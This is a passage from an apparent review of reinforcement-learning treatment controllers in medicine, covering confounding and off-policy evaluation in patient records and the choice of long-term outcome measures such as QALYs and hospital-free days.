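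These experiments are good evidence that a controller can exploit a wrong proxy, and that the remedies can limit the damage when the proxy is cost and the goal is a glucose score. They don't test whether a good glucose score ensures long-term health. Researchers would need a different simulator to test that, with the risk index as the proxy and complications as the true reward.

Such a simulator would have to follow patients for years. Ten years of 5-minute steps is about 180 times as long as the present runs, and over that time patients age, gain or lose weight, and respond differently to insulin. The simulator would also need to model cumulative damage to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart, so that poor glucose control in one year can cause harm many years later. Severe lows would need lasting consequences too, instead of only a high score at the time.

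The hardest part is modelling the link between dosing and complications. If the simulator calculated kidney damage from average glucose alone, any controller that improved average glucose would protect the kidneys by assumption. The simulator would also have to include other ways insulin treatment can affect health, such as weight gain and large swings in glucose, with effects estimated from patient data. Researchers could then check its predictions against the complications in each group of a long randomised trial not used to build it. Even if the simulator passed, it might be wrong about a new controller that dosed insulin in a way no trial had included.

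## Can long-term treatment effects be learned from past records?

A simulator that linked insulin doses to kidney disease would need patient data to estimate that link. A surrogate index, a clinic that sets glucose targets, and a controller that learns directly from survival would need patient data too. Existing records are an obvious source, because some follow hundreds of thousands of patients for years. Critics object that doctors chose the treatments in those records for reasons that also affect patients' outcomes, and that very few patients received the treatment a new policy would give.

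### Confounding by severity

Gottesman and colleagues give the example of sepsis patients who receive fluid earlier because they are sicker, and then do worse. The table shows 1,000 invented patients.

| Patients | Early fluid | Deaths | Later fluid | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Very ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

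Early fluid prevents a fifth of deaths among both the less ill and the very ill, yet nearly twice as many patients die after early fluid as after later fluid. A controller without data on how ill patients were would learn to delay fluid. If the chart records severity, the analyst can apply the death rates for each treatment to everyone in that severity group, and so compare the treatments across all the patients. Half are less ill and half are very ill, so 24 per cent would die if everyone had early fluid and 30 per cent if everyone had it later.

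Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the recorded score wrongly classes a quarter of the very ill patients as less ill. Adjusting for that score gives estimated death rates of 30.0 per cent with early fluid and 26.5 per cent with later fluid, so early fluid still looks harmful even though it is the better treatment.

Repeated decisions make the problem harder. The morning's dose partly determines a patient's condition at noon, which then influences the doctor's choice of afternoon dose. Statistical methods can deal with this by working through the decisions in order, but only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's later health at every decision. This assumption is called *sequential ignorability*. For a statin adviser with a visit every three months, it must hold at all 40 visits in ten years.

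### Why long horizons leave so few comparable patients

Even perfect records may contain hardly anyone who received the treatment in question. Importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose care matched the new policy throughout. If doctors agree with the policy 90 per cent of the time, independently at each of 120 monthly decisions, the share of patients who follow it for all ten years is

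0.9¹²⁰ ≈ 0.0000032

or about 3 in a million. A cohort of 450,000 patients would contain one or two of them. For a tenth of patients to match the policy for all 120 months, doctors would have to agree with it 98.1 per cent of the time. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate small changes to current practice over ten years, but not a substantially new strategy.

More patients match than this calculation gives, because agreement is correlated from month to month. A patient who takes the recommended statin in March will probably take it in April too. But patients who stay on one drug for ten years are also the ones who tolerate it and keep their appointments, which reintroduces confounding.

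*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the general problem the "curse of horizon" and notes that it arises even with data that look ideal. Suppose doctors tossed a coin at each of 20 visits to choose between two drugs. There would be no confounding, and half the patients would have received each drug at every visit. Yet only about one patient in a million would have received treatments that all matched a policy specifying one drug at each visit.

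### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for complete matches by estimating the policy's value one decision at a time. It starts with a rough estimate of Q and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, fitted to the recorded steps:

Q_new(s, a) = E[R + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_old(s′, a′)]

The sum is over the treatments a′ that the new policy π might choose in the next state. Fitted Q-evaluation uses a sum because it scores a fixed policy, whereas Q-learning takes the maximum because it searches for the best one. A patient who follows the policy in March but not in April still provides evidence about March. In the ten-year example, 90 per cent of the recorded decisions are therefore useful, although almost nobody follows the policy throughout.

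For example, a policy might prescribe a statin at two visits, when no recorded patient took it at both. Among patients who took it at the first visit, 70 per cent were at low risk by the second. Among other patients who took it at the second visit, 95 per cent of those at low risk and 85 per cent of those at high risk then avoided a heart attack. Fitted Q-evaluation combines the two groups:

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92 per cent

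This calculation assumes that low-risk patients are alike, however they came to be at low risk. If people who are at low risk without drugs have healthier arteries than people whose risk a statin has lowered, the 92 per cent estimate is too high. The problem is especially serious for late outcomes, because damage to arteries or kidneys builds up over years and the latest blood test may not reveal it.

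The method also needs a model that can represent the true values, and any error in a later value passes back to earlier decisions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that an accurate estimate is possible without exponentially many patients, if every policy's values are a weighted sum of known features and the records cover the relevant situations. But the number of patients that guarantees accuracy rises with the seventh power of the number of decisions, so going from 10 decisions to 120 multiplies it by about 36 million. A real problem may need far fewer patients than this worst-case number, but the result does not establish that ordinary medical records will be enough.

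*Doubly robust* estimates combine the two approaches. They start with the value model's prediction and correct it at each step with a weighted version of its error:

V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ × [R + γV′_DR − Q̂(s, a)]

Here ρ is the importance-sampling weight for that one decision, and V′_DR is the same estimate from the next step onwards.

| Method | What must be accurate | What goes wrong over many decisions |
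|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The probability that doctors gave each treatment | A few patients receive nearly all the weight |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The predicted value of each state and treatment | Errors in later values distort earlier ones |
| Doubly robust | At least one of the two | Both problems can occur together |

All three methods also need sequential ignorability, and records in which doctors sometimes gave the treatments the policy recommends. Because the methods share these requirements, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis adviser in which a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes doses and a separate value model picks among them. This keeps most recommendations close to ordinary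 practice, where the records contain more evidence. The doubly robust estimate for the adviser was 0.214 higher than the doctors' score on the study's reward scale (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. But if doctors reacted to something the chart omits, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

### Random doses that beat the doctors

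The evaluation method can determine which policy ranks first. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared ten sepsis policies under three rewards, using nine performance measures in the whole test group and in 12 subgroups. Five random starts brought the total to 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one from a network that imitated doctors. The other five were crude rules, such as giving no drugs, the largest doses or random doses.

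The program that won most often depended on the reward. When the reward was an early-warning score based on vital signs, it was a standard form of deep Q-learning. When the reward was survival, it was conservative Q-learning, a variant that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records. When the reward was based on organ failure, the network that imitated doctors won more often than any reinforcement learning program.

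Some of the scores were plainly wrong. Under the early-warning reward, the doctors' recorded treatment scored −4.39. Random doses scored better, at −3.84, under weighted importance sampling, and always giving the largest doses scored −0.19 under the doubly robust method. Nobody would treat sepsis patients in either of these ways because of such scores, but a learned policy with the same scores might well look like a success.

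Luo and colleagues traced part of the error to the model that estimates how likely doctors were to give each treatment. Importance sampling divides by this probability, so patients with the most unusual treatment get the largest weights, and the model was often least accurate for them. Recalibrating the model made the largest weights even larger. The study used only one sepsis dataset, so the rankings might be more stable elsewhere. Still, scoring a random policy is an easy way to check an evaluation method, and a method that ranks that policy above doctors fails the check.

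### A gain that vanished with the prognosis

After a stroke caused by a blocked artery, doctors must decide which drugs to give to prevent further clots and whether to add a statin. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained controllers to choose among six such treatments early in the hospital stay and again at discharge. The main data came from 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry. The outcome was the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

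Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 rewards, though not every combination. In a first comparison, which used the same reward for all five families, none did detectably better than doctors. Rhee then used only conservative Q-learning for the detailed tests and scored the results with fitted Q-evaluation.

| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
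| Disability at three months | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Same, with prognosis removed | 44,894 | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability at three months and early worsening | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Same, with prognosis removed from both parts | 44,894 | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Same, with prognosis removed | 35,744 | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

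One point on the disability scale corresponds to about 0.167 in the reward, so even the apparent gain of 0.0069 equals only about 0.04 of a point. A researcher who did no further analysis could still have reported that the controller beat the doctors.

To remove prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. The prediction accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between patients. The corrected final reward is

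r = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

Suppose one patient has a milder stroke and a predicted score of 2, and another has a severe stroke and a predicted score of 5. They receive different drugs, but the choice of drug makes no difference, and both patients end up with their predicted scores. The original rewards are about −0.33 and −0.83, while the corrected rewards are both 0. A value model that adjusts imperfectly for severity will attribute some of the 0.5 gap between the original rewards to the drugs. Attributing 1.4 per cent of that gap to them would create an error as large as the whole apparent gain.

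If values were estimated exactly, the correction would change nothing, because a patient's prognosis is fixed before the first drug and affects the value of every policy equally. The one-year results are the cleaner test, because the corrected three-month reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery. The fall from 0.0133 to −0.0004 suggests that the value model had counted prognosis as an effect of treatment. One possible reason is that the controller's state contained only 421 facts about each patient, while the prediction used 743. Part of the fall may also reflect a different policy, because each reward produced its own controller.

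Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding* and argues that a common check, the *E-value*, misses it. The E-value is meant to measure how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had a very high E-value, about 18, but Rhee's version mostly measures precision because it divides the gain by its standard error. The study describes this version as non-standard. Counting all 15 test results as independent would raise the E-value to 302 without increasing the gain.

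The registry also shows that even two decisions can leave too few comparable patients for evaluation. For the controller trained on the standard three-month reward, the effective sample size was 94 patients out of 44,894. It often recommended an anticoagulant, which slows clotting, without a statin. Doctors had prescribed this regimen to only 2.5 per cent of patients. Gains read directly from the controller's own Q estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from a separate fitted Q-evaluation.

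### How far the stroke result reaches

The correction can remove part of a real benefit. About 90 per cent of the patients received a statin, so a model that predicts their disability partly predicts how they do on statins. Subtracting that prediction therefore removes some of the drug's effect. Rhee added known effects to artificial outcomes and found that the correction removed 24 to 26 per cent of each effect. In a separate calculation, the loss was up to 27 per cent. Allowing for that loss raises the corrected three-month gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 0.03 of a point of disability. These calculations assume that treatment helps everyone equally.

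The corrected estimates were also unstable. When Rhee removed prognosis from the final reward but not from the penalty for early worsening, the controller was estimated to be 0.0065 worse than the doctors, and the interval for the difference was entirely below zero. The results give more reason to doubt the apparent gain than to accept any particular corrected figure.

Other features of the study limit how widely the result applies. It used one registry of large Korean hospitals that already follow guidelines closely, so there was little to improve. Of the 421 facts in the state, 98.3 per cent barely changed between the two decisions, so the decisions amounted almost to a single choice and were a poor test of long treatment sequences. Disability at three months may also be the wrong outcome, because these drugs mainly prevent later strokes.

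Rhee looked directly at later strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Rhee found that strokes were 1 percentage point more common among those who took an anticoagulant, even though trials established long ago that anticoagulants prevent strokes in such patients. Rhee attributes the reversed result to confounding, since those who received the drug had suffered more severe strokes, and only 527 patients went without it.

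### Records that put effects before causes

Another error arises before learning begins, when researchers divide irregular records into equal time steps. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 1 pm, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 1.30, and the pressure recovers by 3. A 4-hour step starting at noon contains all three events. If a program takes both the patient's state and the dose from that step, the state already includes the recovery the drug produced. The program then learns to choose doses using information recorded after the drug was given. *Off by a beat* (2026) deals with this kind of misalignment in sepsis models.

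The usual remedy, taking the state from the previous block, can make the reason for treatment look like its result. If a patient collapses and is then given a vasopressor within the same block, the record appears to show a stable patient who received the drug and then collapsed.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens in data from intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a nurse or doctor changed the insulin rate after a glucose reading and both events fell in the same block, the processed data reversed their order more than 70 per cent of the time. Averaging within blocks also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

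They then tested the consequences on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A simulated clinician made decisions at irregular intervals, and three kinds of program learned from its records, either with the original times or after conversion to fixed time steps. With 4-hour steps, every program did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than programs trained on the original times. Fitted Q-evaluation on data in 2-hour or 4-hour blocks did not reveal the problem, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved.

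Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate with the original times. That is encouraging for the method, but the simulated clinician was a program and had none of the unrecorded impressions that guide a real doctor. Sun and Tang also got their best overall results for sepsis with 1-hour and 2-hour steps instead of the conventional 4-hour steps, although short steps reduce the effective sample size. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had converted their data to fixed steps and 45 had evaluated their programs only on historical data.

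### Richer data

Researchers who defend learning from records agree that many past studies were careless, but think better data and methods can fix most of the problems. The simplest proposal is to record more of what doctors know. Pei and colleagues' system, MORE-CLEAR, uses a language model to extract extra information about the patient's state from clinical notes. For example, a doctor might choose a ventilator because the patient "looks exhausted", a reason that appears in the notes but not in the blood tests.

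Richer data would be convincing only if an analysis using it reproduced effects that trials have already established. In a stroke registry, for instance, adding the notes should make anticoagulants look protective in patients with atrial fibrillation. The analysis should also find no effect on outcomes that the drug cannot influence.

Past records can show a treatment's effect only when doctors treat similar patients differently for reasons unrelated to how those patients will fare. Adding clinical notes to the data can reveal that this rarely happened, but can't fix it. If the notes fully explain why each patient received a treatment, similar patients will nearly always have received the same one, leaving almost no one for comparison. Even without notes, 78 per cent of the patients in Rhee's study had a more than 90 per cent chance of receiving a statin, given their recorded characteristics.

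### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event supplies that variation. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, guidance from a US health research agency, lists three designs that use it. *Instrumental variables* are factors that affect patients' health only by changing which treatment they get. *Regression discontinuity* compares patients just above and just below a cut-off for treatment. *Difference-in-differences* compares changes over time between places that adopted a treatment and places that didn't.

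Rhee tried two ways to estimate the effects of anti-clotting drugs from past records. The first relied on differences in how readily hospitals prescribed anticoagulants, which might have served as an instrument. But patient characteristics differed with the hospital's prescribing rate in 10 of 28 checks, so the hospitals probably differed in other ways that affected recovery. The second compared hospitals before and after they adopted a combination of two anti-clotting drugs. It failed because outcomes were already changing at different rates between hospitals.

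A cut-off could work better for statins. If doctors offer them at a ten-year risk of 10 per cent, patients at 9.9 and 10.1 per cent should be almost identical apart from treatment. Researchers would have to show that the cut-off changed prescribing and nothing else. They would also need the difference in treatment to last, but many patients at 9.9 per cent will pass 10 per cent within a year and start the drug. The comparison would also measure only the effect of starting a statin at about 10 per cent risk, not that of a policy that adjusts treatment over 40 visits.

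### Bounds on hidden confounding

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the remaining confounding could distort the estimate of a policy's value. The analyst chooses a limit, Γ, on the influence of hidden factors. At Γ = 2, a hidden factor can make one patient's odds of treatment up to twice those of another patient with the same record. The analyst then calculates the range of values the policy could have within that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding if this range is narrow, but hidden factors could account for the whole apparent benefit if it is wide.

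In the fluid example, the odds of receiving early fluid were 4 to 1 for very ill patients and 1 to 4 for the others. If the chart omitted severity, the analyst would have to allow for Γ = 16, and few results would hold at that value.

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues developed bounds for sequences in which hidden factors affect only one decision. In a sepsis simulation, their method could distinguish policies with and without antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, whereas a simpler bound failed beyond 1.75. They argue that hidden factors could plausibly affect only one decision in their two examples, sepsis treatment and support for autistic children.

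That assumption is much less plausible for a statin adviser, since a doctor's impression of the patient matters at every visit. If hidden factors could distort the weight at each decision by up to 10 per cent, the total distortion after 120 decisions could reach 1.1¹²⁰, or about 93,000-fold. Real errors would partly cancel, but a bound has to allow for the worst case. To be useful for long-term treatment, the bounds would have to show that the policy still beats current care when hidden factors affect every decision, at a value of Γ that clinicians consider realistic. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) also describes sensitivity analysis as relatively underdeveloped for the time until an event, such as a death or a heart attack, which is the kind of outcome that matters here.

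### Imitating a trial with records

*Target-trial emulation* prevents many errors by making researchers design a trial before they analyse the records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists what the plan must specify: who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how patients are assigned to them, when follow-up starts, how long it lasts, which outcome counts, which effect to estimate and how to analyse the data. The start of follow-up is especially important for late outcomes. If researchers compare people who took a statin for five years with people who never took one, the first group cannot contain anyone who died in year two, so the drug looks protective even if it does nothing. An emulated trial starts follow-up for both groups on the day they become eligible.

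The method has agreed with trials better than most of the evidence from learned controllers has. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 randomised trials with insurance data, and its estimates correlated with the trials' results at 0.82. *Design differences explain variation in results* attributes variation in the results to differences between the trials and their emulations, which suggests that closer emulations would agree better. However, the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria could be measured in insurance claims, so the correlation is probably higher than typical emulations would achieve.

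Less selective comparisons give more mixed results. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 reviews and found little average difference between observational studies and trials. But 43.2 per cent of the comparisons differed extremely, and in 17.6 per cent the difference was statistically significant and the two estimates pointed in opposite directions. A small average difference is therefore weak evidence that the estimate for any one controller is accurate.

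Researchers can also apply emulation to learned policies. In a rheumatoid arthritis example, *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (2025) compares the average outcome if everyone followed a learned rule with the average under doctors' own choices. It recommends also comparing the rule with current guidelines, since a rule might beat average practice only because doctors often depart from the guidelines. For repeated decisions, *Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Irregularly Observed Data* (2025) imitates a trial that randomises patients again at each stage. Its example has two stages, far fewer than the 40 visits of a statin adviser.

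Emulation can't make up for missing patients or unrecorded reasons for treatment. Its defenders would have to show that it reproduces the results of trials that tested whole treatment policies and followed patients for years. Such checks are scarce even for simpler questions. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* found 106 pairs of emulations and real trials, 93 per cent of them about drugs. Of the 541 papers excluded after full-text review, 446 had emulated only a hypothetical trial, so there was no real result to compare. A new controller also has no real trial for comparison, because nobody has yet treated patients on its advice. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* treats emulated results in such cases as hypotheses that still need confirmation.

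## Which long-term outcome should count, and can it be measured?

Ciani and colleagues define a final outcome that matters to patients as one that reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. These goals can conflict, since a treatment may lengthen life but leave the patient less able to enjoy it. Choosing which to reward is partly a question of values, so researchers could disagree even if they knew exactly how a treatment affects patients. The choice is also a practical one, because a controller can learn only from recorded outcomes.

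### What each measure counts

| Outcome | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Death by a fixed day | Whether the patient is alive on, say, day 90 | The health of survivors, and any death on day 91 |
| Event-free survival | Time until death or a first complication | How serious the event was, and life after it |
| Functional scale | What the patient can do on the day of assessment | Pain, mood, and the time before and after that day |
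| Days alive at home | Survival and time out of hospital | How well the patient is at home |
| Patient-reported quality of life | Health as the patient experiences it | Patients who have died or cannot answer |
| Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) | Length and quality of life together | Differences between the patient's values and the public's |

If the reward depends only on whether a patient is alive after five years, the controller gets the same reward for a patient who dies after four years as for one who dies after a week. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (Paul and Greiner, 2025) instead evaluates treatment rules by restricted mean survival time, the average time before the event up to a set limit. With a five-year limit and death as the event, the first patient counts as four years and the second as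 almost zero.

Functional scales add detail about survivors, but the steps between scores are rarely equal in value. The stroke study described earlier divided the modified Rankin score by 6 to get its basic reward. Going from no symptoms to minor ones (0 to 1) therefore lowered the reward as much as going from severe disability to death (5 to 6).

### What a survival reward ignores in intensive care

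A reward based only on survival would be the same for every patient who survives intensive care, although many have lasting physical, cognitive or psychological problems, known together as post-intensive care syndrome. *Communicating to Patients and Families About Post-Intensive Care Syndrome* describes an analysis of 406 survivors. Three months after their illness, 38 per cent had cognitive impairment, 26 per cent had new limits on everyday activities and 33 per cent had symptoms of depression. At 12 months, 44 per cent were free of the syndrome.

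The problems can last. *Estimated prevalence of post-intensive care cognitive impairment* (Ho, Lee and Wang, 2025) pooled studies of survivors' thinking and memory. According to *Neurological Complications in Intensive Care Units*, that analysis found 45 to 50 per cent of survivors impaired in the first six months and about 30 per cent after a year. *Two-year trajectory of functional recovery and quality of life* found the syndrome in 72 to 82 per cent of ventilated COVID-19 patients at each of four surveys.

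However, patients who leave intensive care in poor condition sometimes recover. *Post-ICU Outcomes in a Low-Resource Setting* followed 62 survivors in Rwanda, of whom 54.8 per cent were totally dependent on others when they left intensive care. By day 90, 48.4 per cent had regained full independence and 12.9 per cent had died. A reward based on function at discharge would not have reflected these recoveries or deaths.

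These figures show how common disability is, but not how much of it a controller could prevent. Some patients had health problems before the illness that put them in intensive care. *Factors influencing long-term health-related quality of life among intensive care unit survivors*, a review, notes that studies did not consistently measure quality of life before that illness, and that comparing survivors with the general population cannot separate old impairments from new ones. A controller's designers would also need this baseline, or they could blame the controller for disabilities that patients already had.

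### Counting days at home

Days alive and out of hospital are easier to collect than questionnaires, and they can be counted for patients who die. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol of a trial comparing fluids with vasopressors, uses them as its main outcome. The trial's planners consulted two sepsis survivors, who considered time at home important. The planners also found that a trial based on deaths by day 90 was not feasible, because only 6.3 per cent of patients in their earlier study had died in hospital. A controller choosing between the same treatments would also have few deaths to learn from.

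*Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 trials and found little agreement on how to count these days. Thirty-two trials scored any death during follow-up as 0, three scored it as −1, and 16 counted the days patients had spent out of hospital before dying. More than half did not report how they scored deaths. The table applies these rules to three invented patients over 90 days.

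| Patient | Death = 0 | Death = −1 | Earlier days kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home after 20 days, dies after 80 | 0 | −1 | 60 |
| Dies in hospital after 5 days | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spends all 90 days in hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trials also differ in how they count days in a nursing home. Thirty-four counted them as hospital-free and 13 counted them as hospital days, so a patient who moved to a nursing home after 20 days in hospital could have 70 hospital-free days or none.

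At least one learned treatment rule already depends on the choice of outcome. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* uses hospital-free days over 28 days to choose which pneumonia patients should get steroids. A patient who dies in hospital scores 0, and so does one who recovers and goes home after a month. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis*, a 2026 trial, scores death as −1 so that it always ranks below survival.

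Scoring death as −1 day at home is enough for a statistical test that only ranks patients, but not for a controller that maximises the average score. Suppose a dose causes one extra death per 100 patients and sends 70 others home a day earlier. If the patient who dies would otherwise have had 60 days at home, the death lowers the total score by 61 and the earlier discharges raise it by 70, so the controller would choose the dose. Designers who find that unacceptable must give death a much lower score or limit the number of deaths separately.

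Patients may not always want death to have the lowest score. Shackleton and colleagues describe an Australian survey in which people who had needed organ support ranked eight health concerns, putting severe disability and being unable to return home at the top and dying at the bottom. People who died could not take part, so the survey probably understates the fear of death. It is still a good reason to doubt that survival alone represents what patients want.

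One proposal is to weight each day at home by the patient's quality of life. In a consensus study that Shackleton and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of respondents preferred this to a plain count of days at home for trials in acute respiratory failure. But they wanted follow-up at least every three months for two years or more, which makes the measure much less convenient.

### Quality-adjusted life years

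QALYs apply the same idea to a whole lifetime. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, multiplies the time a patient spends in each state of health by that state's quality weight, or *utility*:

QALYs = u₁t₁ + u₂t₂ + u₃t₃ + …

Here t is the number of years in a state and u is its utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Patients describe their own health, usually with the EQ-5D questionnaire. The questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). A table of values, based on a survey of the public, then converts the answers into a utility.

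Suppose treatment A gives a patient ten years at a utility of 0.90, and treatment B gives twelve years at 0.76. A yields 10 × 0.90 = 9.0 QALYs and B yields 12 × 0.76 = 9.12, so B is slightly better. A controller rewarded only for survival would also choose B, but the difference in reward would be two years instead of 0.12 QALYs.

### Two kinds of discounting

NICE normally reduces the value of future health by 3.5 per cent a year. If each year's health counts at the end of the year, the total is

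discounted QALYs = Σ uₖ / (1 + r)ᵏ

where uₖ is the utility in year k and r is the yearly discount rate. The extra two years under treatment B come last, so they lose the most.

| Yearly rate | A: ten years at 0.90 | B: twelve years at 0.76 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 9.12 | B |
| 1.5% | 8.30 | 8.29 | A, barely |
| 3.5% | 7.48 | 7.34 | A |

Every row uses the same patient, treatments and evidence. NICE will consider the 1.5 per cent rate only for people who would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, and only if the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health and keep them there for a very long time.

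The ethical rate r expresses a judgement about how much future health is worth today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* describes discounting as a way to compare social costs and benefits from different years on a consistent basis. A controller's discount factor γ has the same mathematical form, but designers usually choose it to make training stable or to match how long a drug acts. With a step of three months, γ = 0.99 is equivalent to about 4 per cent a year, close to NICE's rate, while the Singapore diabetes controller's γ of 0.9 would be equivalent to 52 per cent. The insulin pump's γ makes tomorrow's health count for far less than today's, which would be hard to defend as an ethical view.

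*Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) argues that programs that learn treatment sequences should not discount rewards, because a decision at any stage can be crucial to the patient's health. This is a good reason not to let the discount factor γ shrink late outcomes by accident, but it doesn't settle whether a healthy year in 2050 should count for as much as one now. Designers can handle the two questions separately by building the ethical discount rate into the reward, so that a healthy year k years away earns 1/1.035ᵏ, and setting γ as close to 1 as training allows. If training requires a lower γ, they can still score the finished policies with the ethical rate alone.

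### Objections to QALYs

The most serious objection is that QALYs undervalue the lives of disabled people. An extra year of life for someone with a utility of 0.6 counts as 0.6 QALYs, compared with 1 for someone in full health. NICE gives each additional QALY the same weight whoever receives it, except in specific circumstances. This does not fully answer the objection, because a year of life still counts for less when the person's utility is lower. NICE also multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients with a condition stand to lose a great deal of health, which helps some disabled people but not all.

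The problem is smaller when a controller compares two treatments for one patient, because any life-extending treatment is better than none, but it returns if the reward subtracts a fixed amount for cost or side effects. With a deduction of 0.7 QALYs, a treatment that adds one year would be worthwhile for the patient in full health (+0.3) but not for the disabled patient (−0.1).

Critics also ask why the public should set the values when patients know what an illness is like. Defenders reply that the public pays for the health service and that anyone may need treatment. That argument suits funding decisions better than treatment decisions, where doctors can ask the patient (see the earlier section on clinicians' and patients' goals).

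The values also change. NICE announced on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new table of values for the EQ-5D, according to Lamb, writing for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Before the switch, NICE commissioned a study that recalculated the QALYs each medicine added in 39 past funding decisions.

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained |
|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +13.7% |
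| Other medicines that extend life | +9.6% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | −37.0% |

The last group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could be disadvantaged, but says that the new values come from better methods and that people's health priorities have probably changed since the 1990s survey. It also warns that the last figure comes from only 11 estimates. A controller trained with the old table could recommend different treatment after retraining with the new one, even though the drugs' effectiveness had not changed.

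The sum also assumes that people who would give up two of their next ten years to be free of an illness would give up four of their next twenty, and that the value of a year does not depend on the years before or after it. Some people's preferences would violate both assumptions. NICE allows analyses that use other measures when there is evidence that the assumptions fail.

The best defence of QALYs is that every alternative contains quality weights too. A survival reward assigns a utility of 1 to every survivor, including one who is permanently confined to bed, and few of its supporters would explicitly choose that value for such a patient.

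### Patients who disappear from the records

Some patients will have no recorded result, whichever outcome designers choose. In the trials that Shackleton and colleagues reviewed, loss to follow-up ranged from none to 28.4 per cent, with a median of 1.1 per cent. Many of those trials could count hospital days from routine records, but measuring quality of life usually requires an answer from the patient. People with severe memory problems or depression may be least likely to reply.

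Suppose researchers contact 100 survivors, 72 reply and 36 of those are independent. That is 50 per cent of those who replied, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. With that much uncertainty, a difference of a few points between two policies would mean little.

Late outcomes add another gap, because the records often end before the event. Researchers call this *censoring*. Take eight invented patients who start a statin, and suppose the reward depends on avoiding a heart attack for five years:

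- Two have a heart attack in the first year.
- Three have no heart attack in two years, and then their records end because they joined late.
- One has a heart attack in the fourth year.
- Two complete five years without one.

Leaving out the three incomplete records gives a success rate of 2/5, or 40 per cent, which is too low because early heart attacks are always counted. Treating the three as successes gives 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, which is too high. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* lets similar patients stand in for those whose records end:

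weight = 1 / probability that the record lasts until the result is known

The two early heart attacks happened before any record ended, so each has a weight of 1. Six patients reached two years without a heart attack, but only half of their records continued, so the three with known results each have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8, the original number of patients. The two successes have a combined weight of 4, so the estimated rate is 4/8, or 50 per cent.

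This is correct only if the patients whose records ended were like those whose records continued. That is plausible for people who joined late, but not for those who stopped coming because they were too ill to travel. Analysts can calculate separate weights by age, frailty and other recorded facts, as *Two-year trajectory of functional recovery and quality of life* did for missing answers, but they can't weight by facts nobody recorded.

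Treatment-learning programs can include such corrections. *Q-learning with censored data* (2012) adapted Q-learning for patients with incomplete records and different numbers of treatment stages, as in advanced lung cancer, where patients receive one to three lines of treatment. Paul and Greiner combine similar weights with decision trees, whose rules doctors can read. These methods can only estimate outcomes for periods that some patients completed, so they cannot provide a ten-year result if no record lasts ten years.

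### When death prevents the outcome

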